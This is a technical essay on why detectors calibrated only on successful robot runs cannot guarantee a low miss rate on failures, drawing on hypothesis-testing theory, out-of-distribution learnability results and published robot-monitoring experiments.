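Suppose we group all possible inputs by score, then make some inputs within a group more common and others rarer while keeping each group's total probability the same. This changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. It works as long as some groups contain different inputs, which is true of practically any score that reduces camera images to one number. A detector based on the score will flag the new inputs exactly as often as the old ones, so its power against them equals its false-alarm rate, which is no better than raising alarms at random at the same rate.

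Jaziri and colleagues respond by replacing the single score with a list of several statistics. A list can distinguish distributions that would look the same under one score, and their experiments suggest that this is useful. The two-workshop argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on the detector using only one number. If a detector leaves any set of possible recordings unflagged, there can be a failure law under which all the failures fall in that set.

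### Sequential tests and e-values

The detectors discussed so far judge each run by one comparison with a threshold. Other statistical methods accumulate evidence as data arrive and let the user check it at any time. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe one family of these, conformal martingales, as a sequential use of conformal p-values. A developer might hope that these methods would detect failures that look normal individually once enough of them have occurred.

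Many of these methods rely on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, here that the run is successful. To bet against that hypothesis, the developer starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by a new e-value after each run and raises an alarm if the product ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If each e-value averages at most 1 given everything that came before, the product reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the robot keeps succeeding. This guarantee is stronger than the per-run one, under which false alarms keep adding up.

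The formula 1/(2√p) is one way to turn a p-value p into an e-value, and it averages exactly 1 when p is uniform between 0 and 1. A run with p = 0.05 multiplies the stake by 2.24, and four such runs in a row raise it from 1 to 25, which triggers the alarm.

In the quiet workshop, though, failed runs score lower than every successful run, so their p-value is 1 and each failure halves the stake. Ten failures in a row reduce the stake to about a thousandth of its previous value, leaving the detector further from an alarm than when it started.

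The developer could bet differently, for instance on unusually low scores as well as high ones. This would catch the quiet workshop's failures, but it could miss others. The payoff has to average at most 1 over all values of p, so if it is above 1 for some values, it has to be below 1 for others, and failures with those p-values will shrink the stake. To rule this out for every possible failure, the developer has to set the payoff to 1 everywhere, and then the stake never grows.

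Some sequential tests limit both kinds of error. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, but it requires the user to specify the distribution of the data when something is wrong, which for a robot is Q.

### "Real failures are not adversarial"

The proof uses an artificial failure distribution in which every failure scores below every success. Nothing forces a real robot's failures to follow this pattern, so an engineer could fairly object that we learn little from this worst case about real failures, such as a robot dropping a nut.

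The objection is correct about robots, but accepting it means dropping the second premise, that the bound has to hold for every Q. Any bound the developer then gets depends on the restriction on Q that replaces this premise, and "not adversarial" is too vague to serve as one. To conclude that the detector misses at most 20% of failures, the developer would have to assume something like "at least 80% of failures score above the threshold", which restates the conclusion.

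A developer could make more informative assumptions. They might know that when the nut slips out, the gripper closes further than it does in any successful run, and that a particular score reacts to this. That would be a good reason to expect an alarm, but it is knowledge about failures, and only about those in which the nut slips out.

Xu and colleagues argue that failed trajectories are out-of-distribution because the training data consist of successful ones. In a sense this is true by definition, since failed runs come from a different distribution. But whether they score high depends on how the robot fails and what the score measures.

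Even when nobody designs failures to be difficult, a detector can catch nearly all of them or very few. Agia and colleagues applied STAC to three sets of failures in simulation. It caught 99% of them when the robot behaved erratically while closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes, 65% in another set of box-closing failures, and 12% when the robot misplaced a cover. STAC looks for inconsistent plans, so it can miss a policy that consistently carries out the wrong plan. Its false-alarm rate was between 3% and 7% on all three test sets. A developer who looked only at false alarms would have had no reason to trust STAC less on the third set than on the first.

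The false-alarm guarantee also needs an assumption, that new successes resemble old ones (exchangeability). One might still object that if developers can assume this, they should also be allowed to assume that failures score high.

Either assumption can be wrong, but a developer would find out in different ways. More successful runs will reveal whether new successes have stopped resembling the calibration runs. For example, Agia and colleagues could see that exchangeability had failed for three of their detectors when those detectors flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. But no number of successful runs will reveal that failures don't score high, so the developer will find that out only by looking at failures, perhaps after the robot has had some in deployment.

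The theorem rules out a miss-rate guarantee that holds for every failure law, but misses may still be rare under the actual one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors of unfamiliar inputs may work well because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, or because the methods face average cases rather than the worst. The calibration data are equally consistent with a low miss rate and a high one.

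A monitor can therefore detect failures without failure data, but a developer can't guarantee that it will without such data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the work on STAC, describes monitors that detect impending failures "without requiring failure data". This accurately describes how a developer builds and calibrates STAC, but the evidence that STAC catches failures comes from test runs in which the robot failed.

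Several of the papers claim no guarantee on the miss rate. Agia and colleagues write in their appendix that their calibration doesn't guarantee the detection of failures, and that no method could without failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. They present STAC's detection rates as an empirical finding. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* bounds only how often the detector wrongly flags successful runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions and relies on experiments for everything else.

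## What testing theory says about an unspecified alternative

A developer with unlimited successful runs would know the nominal law P0 exactly but nothing about the failure law Q. Statisticians call this problem testing P0 against an unspecified alternative, and have studied it for almost a century. Their results show how much power a detector can have when nothing is assumed about Q.

### The best detector depends on the failures

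Suppose first that the developer knows both P0 and Q. For each recording x of a run, the detector can then compute the likelihood ratio q(x)/p0(x), which is how many times more likely the recording is in a failed run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm if the ratio is above a constant c, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α. (If many recordings have a ratio of exactly c, the detector may have to flag some of them at random.) Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other detector with a false-alarm rate of α or less has higher power.

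This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* (third edition, 2005), a standard textbook, place it near the start of their chapter on most powerful tests. The proof is short. Let A(x) be 1 if this detector raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't, and let B(x) be the same for a rival. A is 1 wherever q(x) is greater than c·p0(x) and 0 wherever it is smaller, so for every x

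[A(x) − B(x)] × [q(x) − c·p0(x)] ≥ 0.

Adding this up over all x gives

power of A − power of B ≥ c × (false-alarm rate of A − false-alarm rate of B).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because A's false-alarm rate is α and B's is at most α. So A has at least as much power as B.

In an invented example, a detector for the peg task measures only how far the gripper has closed around the nut. In one workshop, failures happen because the nut slips out, and in another because the robot grips it askew.

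| Gripper | Successful runs | Failures: nut slips out | Failures: nut gripped askew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly shut | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Unusually wide | 5% | 10% | 70% |

In the workshop where the nut slips out, the likelihood ratio is highest for a nearly shut gripper (60/5 = 12), so the best detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags those runs and catches 60% of failures. In the workshop where the robot grips the nut askew, the best detector flags an unusually wide gripper and catches 70%. The first detector catches only 5% of failures in the second workshop, and the second catches only 10% in the first. A developer could flag each kind of run half the time, which catches 35% of slips and 37.5% of askew grips, but no detector with a 5% false-alarm rate matches the best one in both workshops.

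If the likelihood ratio rises with the same score for many failure laws, flagging the highest scores is the best choice whichever of those laws is true. Developers who put a threshold on a score are in effect hoping for something like this, but the condition requires more than failures scoring higher overall. The lecture notes *Testing*, from the University of Washington's statistics department, give the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, as a counterexample.

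Suppose successful runs have Cauchy scores centred at 0, with half of them between −1 and 1, and failed runs have the same distribution centred at 1. A threshold at the 95th percentile of successes is 6.3, and only 5.9% of failures score above it, because very high scores are nearly as common in successful runs as in failed ones. The best detector with the same 5% false-alarm rate flags scores between about 1.37 and 1.94 and catches 12.9% of failures, but finding that interval requires knowing how failure scores are distributed.

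### One hundred cells

Suppose the developer knows P0 but not Q. Divide all possible recordings into 100 cells so that a successful run is equally likely to land in each. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can flag 5 of the cells.

Each of 100 possible failure laws puts every failed run in a single cell, with a different cell for each law. The detector catches all failures under 5 of these laws and none under the other 95, so its average power over the 100 laws is 5%, whichever 5 cells the developer chose.

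Each of these laws is far from P0 in total-variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The gap is largest for the event of landing in the failure cell, which has probability 1 in failed runs and 0.01 in successful ones. The distance is therefore 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

A large distance means that a good detector exists. When a developer knows both laws, the lowest achievable sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is one minus the distance, here 0.01. The detector that achieves it flags only the failure cell, so it catches every failure and interrupts 1% of successes, but the developer has to know which cell that is. With 10,000 cells the distance would be 0.9999, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would still miss every failure under 9,500 of the 10,000 failure laws. Requiring failures to be very different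 from successes therefore puts no useful lower limit on a detector's power.

Failures that all land in one cell are an extreme case. If they instead spread evenly over any ten cells, the distance becomes 0.9. The detector then misses every failure for 58% of the possible choices of ten cells. Its power never exceeds 50%, and its average power over all the choices is again 5%.

Raising alarms at random in 5% of runs gives 5% power under each of the 100 one-cell laws. A detector's lowest power can't exceed its average across these laws, so no detector with a 5% false alarm rate can guarantee more than 5% power.

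A real developer would use a sensible score to choose the cells rather than choosing them blindly, and might catch nearly every failure. But that power would come from what the developer knows or guesses about failures, not from P0.

### A limited budget of power

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data come from P0 without specifying a particular alternative. A detector that flags unfamiliar runs is such a test. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that any goodness-of-fit test has power close to its false-alarm rate against all but a limited set of alternatives.

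The 100 cells give a simple version of the result, in which we take the difference between the detector's power and 5% for each one-cell law, square it, and add up the squares. The five detected laws contribute 0.95² each and the 95 missed laws 0.05² each, for a total of 4.75. Flagging a different five cells leaves the total unchanged, and flagging more cells at random, each less often, lowers it. The developer can therefore choose which laws the detector has power against but can't raise the total above 4.75.

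Janssen proves a similar limit for continuous data. In his setting, an alternative departs from P0 in some shape, by some distance. Two shapes are orthogonal if their product averages to zero, as with sine waves that complete different numbers of cycles, and there are infinitely many shapes that are all orthogonal to one another. For each shape, take the largest difference between the test's power and α at any distance up to K. The squares of these differences, added up over all the orthogonal shapes, come to at most

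α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

For α = 0.05 and distance K = 2, the sum of (power − α)² over the orthogonal shapes is at most about 2.55. Each shape that a test detects with at least 50% power adds at least 0.45² to this sum, so no test can reach 50% power against more than 12 of the infinitely many orthogonal shapes at this distance. A test designed for one particular shape, by comparison, has 64% power against that shape.

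The limit arises because an alarm has probability α in successful runs, so its variance is at most α(1 − α). The extra power against a shape depends on how strongly the alarm correlates with that shape's likelihood ratio. In successful runs, the ratios for orthogonal shapes are independent, so each accounts for a separate part of the alarm's variance. An alarm that correlates strongly with a few of them can therefore correlate only weakly with the rest.

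Janssen says the result won't surprise statisticians. He advises finding out which alternatives a test is good at detecting, and choosing a test using knowledge of the alternatives likely to occur in practice. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, reports that no adaptive test, in which the direction is chosen from the data, is superior overall.

### Many test runs, or one

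Goodness-of-fit tests nevertheless have a good reputation, partly because many are consistent, meaning that their power against any fixed alternative approaches 100% as the test data accumulate. One well-known example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of P0.

The same test is much weaker with a single observation. Suppose a detector's score is rescaled so that successful runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the one observed run scores x, the largest gap is the greater of x and 1 − x. The 5% version of the test therefore raises an alarm if x is below 0.025 or above 0.975, and misses every failure that scores in between.

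In the 100-cell example, no 5% test of a single run can average more than 5% power over the 100 one-cell failure laws, but a test of two runs can have 100% power against all of them. Suppose both runs come from the same unknown law, and the developer raises an alarm if they land in the same cell. Two successful runs do this 1% of the time, while two runs from any one-cell failure law always do. More varied failures take more runs to detect. If failures spread evenly over ten cells, raising an alarm when at least two of three runs land in the same cell gives a 3% false-alarm rate and 28% power.

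Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, shows how the required amount of data grows with the number of cells. He considers every alternative whose absolute differences from P0, summed over the cells, are at least some fixed δ. (This sum is twice the total-variation distance between the cell probabilities, so it is 1.98 for the one-cell laws.) There are tests whose error rates shrink exponentially for all these alternatives at once if and only if the number of cells grows no faster than the number of observations. Barron counts only the cells needed to cover nearly all of P0's probability.

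These results require repeated observations from the law being tested. A robot's monitor has only one, the run in progress. The calibration runs don't add to this number, because they all come from P0. In deployment, failed runs also arrive mixed with successful ones, which makes a match harder to interpret. A developer could still usefully apply a goodness-of-fit test to a week of runs to learn that a robot has started to fail in some new way. But the alarm would come after several failures and would apply only to the week as a whole.

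A single run contains hundreds of time steps, but they are not independent draws from one failure distribution. If the nut slips out near the end, most of the earlier steps may look like those of a successful run, and the later steps all follow from the same slip. Another failed run might go wrong in a completely different way.

### When learning is possible

The classical results assume that P0 is known. The theory of out-of-distribution detection instead assumes access to examples of P0 and concerns when an algorithm can learn a good rule from them. Fang and colleagues call the problem learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the examples accumulate, at the same rate for every pair of laws under consideration. Detecting robot failures from successes alone corresponds to their one-class case.

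If the success and failure distributions can be any pair, the problem isn't learnable for any nontrivial class of rules, because the two distributions may overlap. When a recording could come from either a success or a failure, the better decision depends on how common failures are, and successful runs don't contain that information.

Assuming that successes and failures never overlap isn't enough either, because Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem for that case. The theorem applies when the rules have limited flexibility (technically, a finite VC dimension), as neural networks of a fixed size generally do. It also requires that, for each input, at least one rule can flag it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

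They also find a condition that makes learning possible. For each P0, a single rule must come close to both the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate against every Q that might accompany P0. If P0 has only finitely many candidates and the inputs are bounded, the problem is learnable exactly when this condition holds.

In the two workshops with identical successes, successes score between 10 and 50, while failures score 80 in one workshop and 5 in the other. A rule that flags every score outside 10 to 50 is right in both, so the condition holds. The condition fails for a detector that can flag only high scores, because it can't catch the failures at 5 without also flagging every success. It fails for any detector if there might be a third workshop where failures are spread over the same scores as successes.

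Fang and colleagues also prove that one-class detection is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite, successes and failures never overlap, and the class of rules includes practically every rule. For example, suppose there are 200 cells, with successes spread evenly over 100 of them and failures confined to the rest. A detector that flags every cell in which no calibration run has landed never misses a failure. With 19 calibration runs it would also interrupt 83% of successes on average, but with 299 runs this falls below 5%.

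Camera images form a finite set too, but a very large one. The number of possible 64 by 64 pixel grey images with 256 shades has nearly 10,000 digits. Practically every new image would land in an empty cell and be flagged by the detector, so the developer needs some reason to treat similar images alike.

### Learning without a fixed number of runs

Garov and Chaudhuri regard these results as too pessimistic, given how well detection often works in practice, so they relax the definition of learnability. The usual definition, which they call uniform, requires a fixed number of examples to be enough for every pair of laws. In their non-uniform version, the algorithm can collect examples for as long as necessary, with no limit known in advance, but it must eventually stop and, with high probability, return a rule with a low error rate.

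Their main procedure works like the rule for empty cells. It accepts an input only if no failure law under consideration could have produced it, given the successes seen so far. Suppose the developer knows that every failure lies more than τ away from every possible success. The procedure then accepts any input within τ of a recorded success and flags the rest. No failure can be that close to a success, so the miss rate is zero from the start. The false-alarm rate starts high and falls as the recorded successes cover more of the region where successes occur. The developer can measure this rate on fresh successful runs and keep adding recorded successes until it is low enough.

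The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results under several assumptions. In every row, successes and failures don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the algorithm decides when to stop | Learnable with a fixed number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between successes and failures | Yes | If successes lie in a region of known maximum size |
| The density of successes, or of failures, changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | If successes lie in a region of known maximum size |
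| Successes occupy a convex region (one with no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| A convex region, and successes have a continuous distribution | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The first row covers laws at the maximum total-variation distance of 1. A variant of the cell example suggests why even this distance isn't enough to guarantee detection. Suppose successes are spread evenly over all but one of a million cells, and failures all land in the missing one. After 300 successes, the developer can't distinguish the missing cell from the others that are still empty. A rule that flags 5% of cells will catch the failures only if the missing cell is one of them. With a million cells, the developer could in principle keep collecting successes until only one cell was empty, but in a continuous space no number of runs is enough.

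Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a fraction f of runs fail, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below f(1 − f) when the only assumption is that there is no overlap. For f = 10% this bound is 9%, while a detector that never raises an alarm is wrong in 10% of runs.

The positive results require the developer to know the minimum distance or the rate of change in advance. If the assumed distance is too large, the balls can contain failures. Even with the right distance, the results don't guarantee accuracy after any particular number of runs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, without a limit on the size of the region where successes occur, no algorithm that uses a fixed number of examples can guarantee an expected error rate below f or (1 − f)/2, whichever is smaller. For f = 10%, this bound is 10%, which is the error rate of a detector that never raises an alarm.

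A size limit makes the number of runs needed finite, but that number may still be too large to be practical. If successful positions filled the whole range of a robot's seven joints, and each ball covered a tenth of the range of each joint, covering them would take at least ten million balls. Real successes probably stay close to a few paths and would need far fewer balls, but that is a further assumption.

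The error rate in these definitions, like plain accuracy, can also look good just because failures are rare. To keep the miss rate below 20% for a policy that fails in 1% of its runs, the developer would need to guarantee an error rate below 0.2%.

The procedure with the balls also controls the opposite error from one-class calibration. It keeps misses at zero if its assumption is right, but it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate.

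## How a failure can score like a success

A detector with a threshold reduces each run to a single score before deciding whether to raise an alarm. Two runs with the same score get the same decision, however different they look on camera. A failure can therefore pass as a success even when the sensors recorded what went wrong.

### Different runs with the same score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for almost any score, some other distribution of runs Q has the same distribution of scores as successful runs. At every threshold, the detector therefore flags runs from Q exactly as often as it flags successful ones. The result requires that, over some range of scores that successful runs reach with positive probability, the score does not determine the recording. Jaziri and colleagues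 later extended this result.

Jaziri and colleagues construct such distributions explicitly, by reweighting runs that share a score. Suppose that at every score value, the robot approaches the peg from the left in half of the successful runs and from the right in the other half. Multiply the probability of the left-hand runs by some λ between 0 and 1, then rescale so that each score value keeps its original total probability. With λ = 1/3, the share of left-hand runs becomes

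(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/4.

The result is Q1. Shrinking the right-hand runs instead gives Q2, in which three quarters of the runs approach from the left. P0, Q1 and Q2 all have the same score distribution, so a threshold that flags 5% of runs from P0 also flags 5% from each of Q1 and Q2. Jaziri and colleagues add the second alternative to the original proposition. It means that the score can't be used to distinguish two kinds of change, even if only one is harmless.

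Because λ is above zero, every run that can occur under Q1 can also occur among successes, and nothing in the construction makes such a run a failure. The argument also works for failures that never look exactly like successes. If every score that successful runs reach is also reached by some failed run, we can replace each successful run with a failed one that has the same score, and the detector will flag 5% of those failures.

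Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposition with points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the origin. Each point's score is the logarithm of the density, which depends only on the point's distance from the origin. If we move every point along a circle centred on the origin until it reaches a single diagonal line, the points all lie on that line but their scores are unchanged.

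This applies directly to logpZO, the score Xu and colleagues introduced. It is a squared distance from the origin, so it doesn't depend on direction. Suppose a network turned successful observations into perfect Gaussian noise in two dimensions. A 5% threshold at a single moment would then be a circle of radius 2.45. Observations that all landed on one line through the origin, with the same distribution of distances as successful ones, would also fall outside the circle 5% of the time.

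A score that gave every possible recording its own number would not meet the condition, but the problem would remain. The alarm has only two values, so we can reweight runs within the flagged and unflagged groups without changing either group's total probability. The detector will then flag 5% of runs from the new distribution too.

Like the two-workshop argument, the proposition doesn't show that a particular robot's failures are hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues point out that if failures never look like successes, the exact density of successful recordings would be a perfect score, because it would be zero for every failure and positive for every success. Real detectors use an approximation of that density or a different score, so their miss rate depends on the scores that failed runs receive.

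### How much the overlap costs

Suppose the scores of successful runs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose the scores of failed runs are also normal, with the same standard deviation and mean μ. A failed run triggers no alarm if it scores 1.645 or less, so

miss rate = Φ(1.645 − μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most z. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer accepts a false-alarm rate of 20%, which lowers the threshold to 0.842.

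| Mean score of failed runs (μ) | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | Miss rate at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 44% |
| 2 | 36% | 12% |
| 3 | 9% | 1.5% |

The successful runs are the same in every row, so a developer who has only those runs can't tell which row applies. At μ = 0 the detector does no better than random alarms, as in the proposition, and at μ = −1 it does worse. To miss only 5% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, μ must be about 3.3.

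Researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. At μ = 2 the AUROC is high, at 92%, but the detector misses more than a third of failures at the 5% threshold.

The average failure score doesn't determine the miss rate either. If half the failures come from a normal distribution centred at 3 and half from one centred at −1, their average score is 1 and the detector misses 54% of them. If they all come from a single normal distribution centred at 1, the average is the same but the detector misses 74%. In the mixed case, nearly all the misses come from the group centred at −1, so the robot could keep making the same mistake without triggering an alarm.

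Modelling the successes more accurately can make failure detection worse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this with almost the same example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Their normal data are centred at 0 and their foreign data at 2, and the detector flags values with low density under a fitted bell curve.

The correct curve is centred at 0, so the detector flags very low values as readily as very high ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flags anything beyond 1.96 in either direction and catches 52% of the foreign data, compared with 64% for a threshold on high values alone. Detection improves as the curve's centre moves left, away from the foreign data, even though the curve then fits the normal data badly. More normal data would move the centre back to 0. The error helps only because it happens to be to the left, and a developer would have to know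 where failures lie to choose that direction on purpose.

### How robots fail with ordinary scores

A robot could plausibly produce failures like those in the row with μ = −1. Agia and colleagues distinguish erratic failures from those in which the policy plans consistently but makes no progress. A policy may confidently put an object in the wrong place, or stall with the arm in mid-air. STAC adds up the differences between successive plans, and a stalled policy that keeps predicting the same motion produces very small differences.

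Such a run may still cross the threshold, because a failed run usually continues until the time limit, which gives small differences longer to add up. The alarm then reflects the length of the run more than anything the robot did wrong.

Scores that a network learns from successful data have a different weakness. Xu and colleagues observed that their learned scores sometimes followed simple information about the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, rather than the much richer camera images. This can work well when the nut slips out of the gripper, and in one of their examples the score rose at that moment. But in another failure on the same task, the nut came to rest on the peg at a slight tilt. If the gripper closes, carries the nut and opens on schedule, a score that mostly follows the gripper may look the same as in a successful run.

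The score network also receives only the two most recent observations and, for some scores, the planned actions. Xu and colleagues chose this short window to avoid overfitting, but it hides mistakes that depend on what happened earlier. A robot that must press three buttons in order can press them in the wrong order while every individual moment looks normal.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) names this as a limitation of its own detector, FIDeL. FIDeL compares patches of the current camera image with patches from every time step of the demonstrations and keeps the best match, so that a robot working slowly or quickly doesn't look abnormal. As a result, an image that belongs at second 20 also looks normal at second 5, and a robot frozen halfway through the task could keep matching the same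 moment of the demonstrations indefinitely.

FIDeL also tolerates differences in position. It can match a patch to one from elsewhere in the image, so a misplaced cup may closely match the cup in the demonstrations. It flags an image only when a chosen percentage of patches exceed their thresholds, and a small misalignment affects only a few patches. Rolland and colleagues say the right balance depends on the task, since some tasks require tolerance to small shifts and others require detecting them.

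A detector can also lose the relevant detail before it computes any score. Many detectors use features, the numbers a network extracts from an image, from a network trained for another task. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. A standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. The training task didn't require the details that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network's features for the two overlapped.

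To see how much any feature-based score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have found differences that it missed. The results come from image classifiers rather than robots, but training a robot's policy to choose the next action similarly does little to make it represent the tilt of a nut that the gripper has already released.

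Sometimes the sensors don't record the difference between success and failure. Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on soldering, among other tasks, and a soldered joint can look fine from above but not conduct. If nothing in the recordings distinguishes a good joint from a bad one, no score based on them can tell the two apart, and the developer needs another measurement, such as an electrical test. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound or touch, mainly to raise alarms sooner, but a microphone might also pick up a failure that the cameras miss, such as a connector that never clicked into place.

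Finally, the score may be wrong about recordings unlike its training data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, adapted here to robots, successes are spread evenly over a million possible recordings and failures over 10,000 others. The developer trains a model to estimate how probable each recording is among successes. Failures should get zero probability, but the model gives them 1% of the total. Each failed recording then gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any successful recording gets. A detector that flags improbable recordings would rank every failure as more normal than every success.

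This model is excellent by most other measures. It generates successes 99% of the time. Its average log-probability for a successful recording is only 0.01 below the ideal, so testing it on more successful runs would hardly reveal the error.

### Unusual runs and failed runs

Even a detector that recognised every unusual run would not be measuring failure. Rolland and colleagues give examples of anomalies that don't matter, such as a fly landing on the table. The table below sorts some of their cases, and some from the peg and button tasks, by whether they are unusual and whether they are failures.

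| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks ordinary** | most calibration runs | nut left at a slight tilt; buttons pressed in the wrong order |
| **Looks unusual** | stray screws on the workbench; someone walking in the background | soldering iron dropped; cup spilled |

One-class calibration separates ordinary-looking runs from unusual ones, while a developer wants to separate successes from failures. The two boundaries agree only to the extent that unusual runs fail and ordinary-looking ones succeed, which varies from task to task. Agia and colleagues found that scores based on how unfamiliar the observations were couldn't separate successes from failures on boxes of new sizes, but a score of the same type did well on a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block. They suggest it did well because unfamiliarity happened to correlate with failure on that task.

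Li and colleagues make a related argument about out-of-distribution detection in general. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and uncertainty-based methods measure whether a classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign. Neither measurement shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

A classifier is uncertain about a photograph of several objects even if the photograph comes from the training distribution, and it can confidently label a striped texture that belongs to none of the known classes. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty-based scores on 14 image classifiers. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the scores missed on average more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

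Even correctly determining whether a robot's run is in distribution also leaves open whether the run will fail. When Xu and colleagues changed their real-robot tasks, some of the successes that set off alarms were slow or jerky, and the team suggests that perhaps they should count as failures. That may be reasonable if the developer cares about smooth motion. But a developer who relabels flagged successes as failures after seeing the alarms will improve the detector's false-alarm rate without changing the detector.

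Whether a run is "unusual", in the sense of having a low density, also depends on the coordinates used to describe it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) examines how densities change when the same data are expressed in different coordinates. Suppose a gripper's opening t runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (wide open), and its density in successful runs is 2t. A rule that flags the 5% of successes with the lowest density flags nearly shut grippers, with t below 0.22. If the software stores the fourth power of t for the same runs, the density of the stored value is highest near zero, and the rule instead flags grippers that are almost wide open, with t above 0.97.

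Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detecting anomalies by likelihood depends on strong assumptions that users tend to leave implicit. Zhang and colleagues reply that a recording that never occurs among successes has a density of zero in any coordinates, so a change of coordinates can't raise its density above that of a real success. This is correct for an exact density, but a learned model usually gives such recordings some positive density, so the choice of coordinates can matter again.

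### Filtering out harmless anomalies

FIDeL uses a separate step to distinguish failures from harmless anomalies. When its anomaly score crosses the threshold, it passes the case to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. The model receives a description of the task, the current image, the best-matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious regions. It classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure, and FIDeL raises an alarm only for a failure.

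The filter addresses the problem of false alarms on harmless anomalies. When Rolland and colleagues relabelled these anomalies as normal on the soldering task, the share of normal observations that their detector correctly left alone fell by 23%. A second threshold on the same score wouldn't have helped much, since a stray screw and a dropped soldering iron might both score high. Jaziri and colleagues likewise found that image detectors' scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones fairly well but overlapped heavily between different kinds of unfamiliar image. The vision-language model can do better because it gets information the score leaves out.

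However, the filter runs only after the threshold has flagged something. It can cancel an alarm, but it never examines a failure that scored below the threshold. For any detector arranged this way,

power with the filter = power without it × share of flagged failures that the filter confirms.

The last factor is at most 1, so the filter can't lower the miss rate at a given threshold. In the normal-score example with μ = 2, the threshold misses 36% of failures, and a perfect filter leaves that figure unchanged. A filter that wrongly clears one flagged failure in ten raises it to 42%. Rolland and colleagues show a soldering run in which their filter removed false alarms but also introduced a few misses.

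A filter can still help indirectly, by letting the developer lower the detector's threshold without interrupting more successful runs. Suppose the developer sets the false-alarm rate at 20% and the filter clears three quarters of the false alarms. The robot is then interrupted in 5% of successful runs, as before. If the filter also wrongly clears one in ten of the failures the detector flags, the two together miss only 21% of failures at μ = 2, but still miss 97% at μ = −1. The developer also needs failed runs to measure how many failures the filter clears, and Rolland and colleagues warn that calling the vision-language model often is costly and slows the detector down.

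Agia and colleagues instead run a vision-language model alongside STAC. The model monitors video of the whole run, and an alarm from either one stops the robot. The pair can therefore catch a stalled arm or a misplaced object even when the STAC score is normal. On test sets made up mainly of such failures, the pair caught 93%, compared with 44% for STAC alone. The model also adds false alarms, which the conformal bound on STAC doesn't cover.

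## How many failures such detectors have missed

Researchers have found miss rates from under 5% to over 95% for detectors calibrated on successful runs, all with a target false-alarm rate of about 5%. The miss rate depends on the score, the task, the policy and how the robot fails, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Fourteen detectors on the same failures

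In their surgical-robot tests, Huang and colleagues set every calibrated detector's threshold from the same 19 successful runs per task and tested it on the same 320 failed runs, so the results can be compared directly. They compared eight scores. Six use camera images, and the team calculated each of these separately for a camera on the robot's wrist and a fixed camera, which makes fourteen detectors in all.

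The team's own score measures how poorly a new image fits the predictions of a model trained only on successful demonstrations. The model bases its predictions on the earlier images and the commands sent to the robot. The table shows this score and some competing scores, all calibrated at α = 0.05.

| Score | Camera | False alarms in 80 successful runs | Failures missed out of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
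| Fit to the model's expectation | wrist | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Fit to the model's expectation | fixed | 0% | 53.8% |
| Unfamiliar observation (logpZO) | wrist | 2.5% | 38.1% |
| Unfamiliar observation (random network distillation) | wrist | 2.5% | 57.8% |
| Disagreement among three policies | both | 2.5% | 67.8% |
| Spread of the policy's sampled actions | both | 0% | 70.6% |
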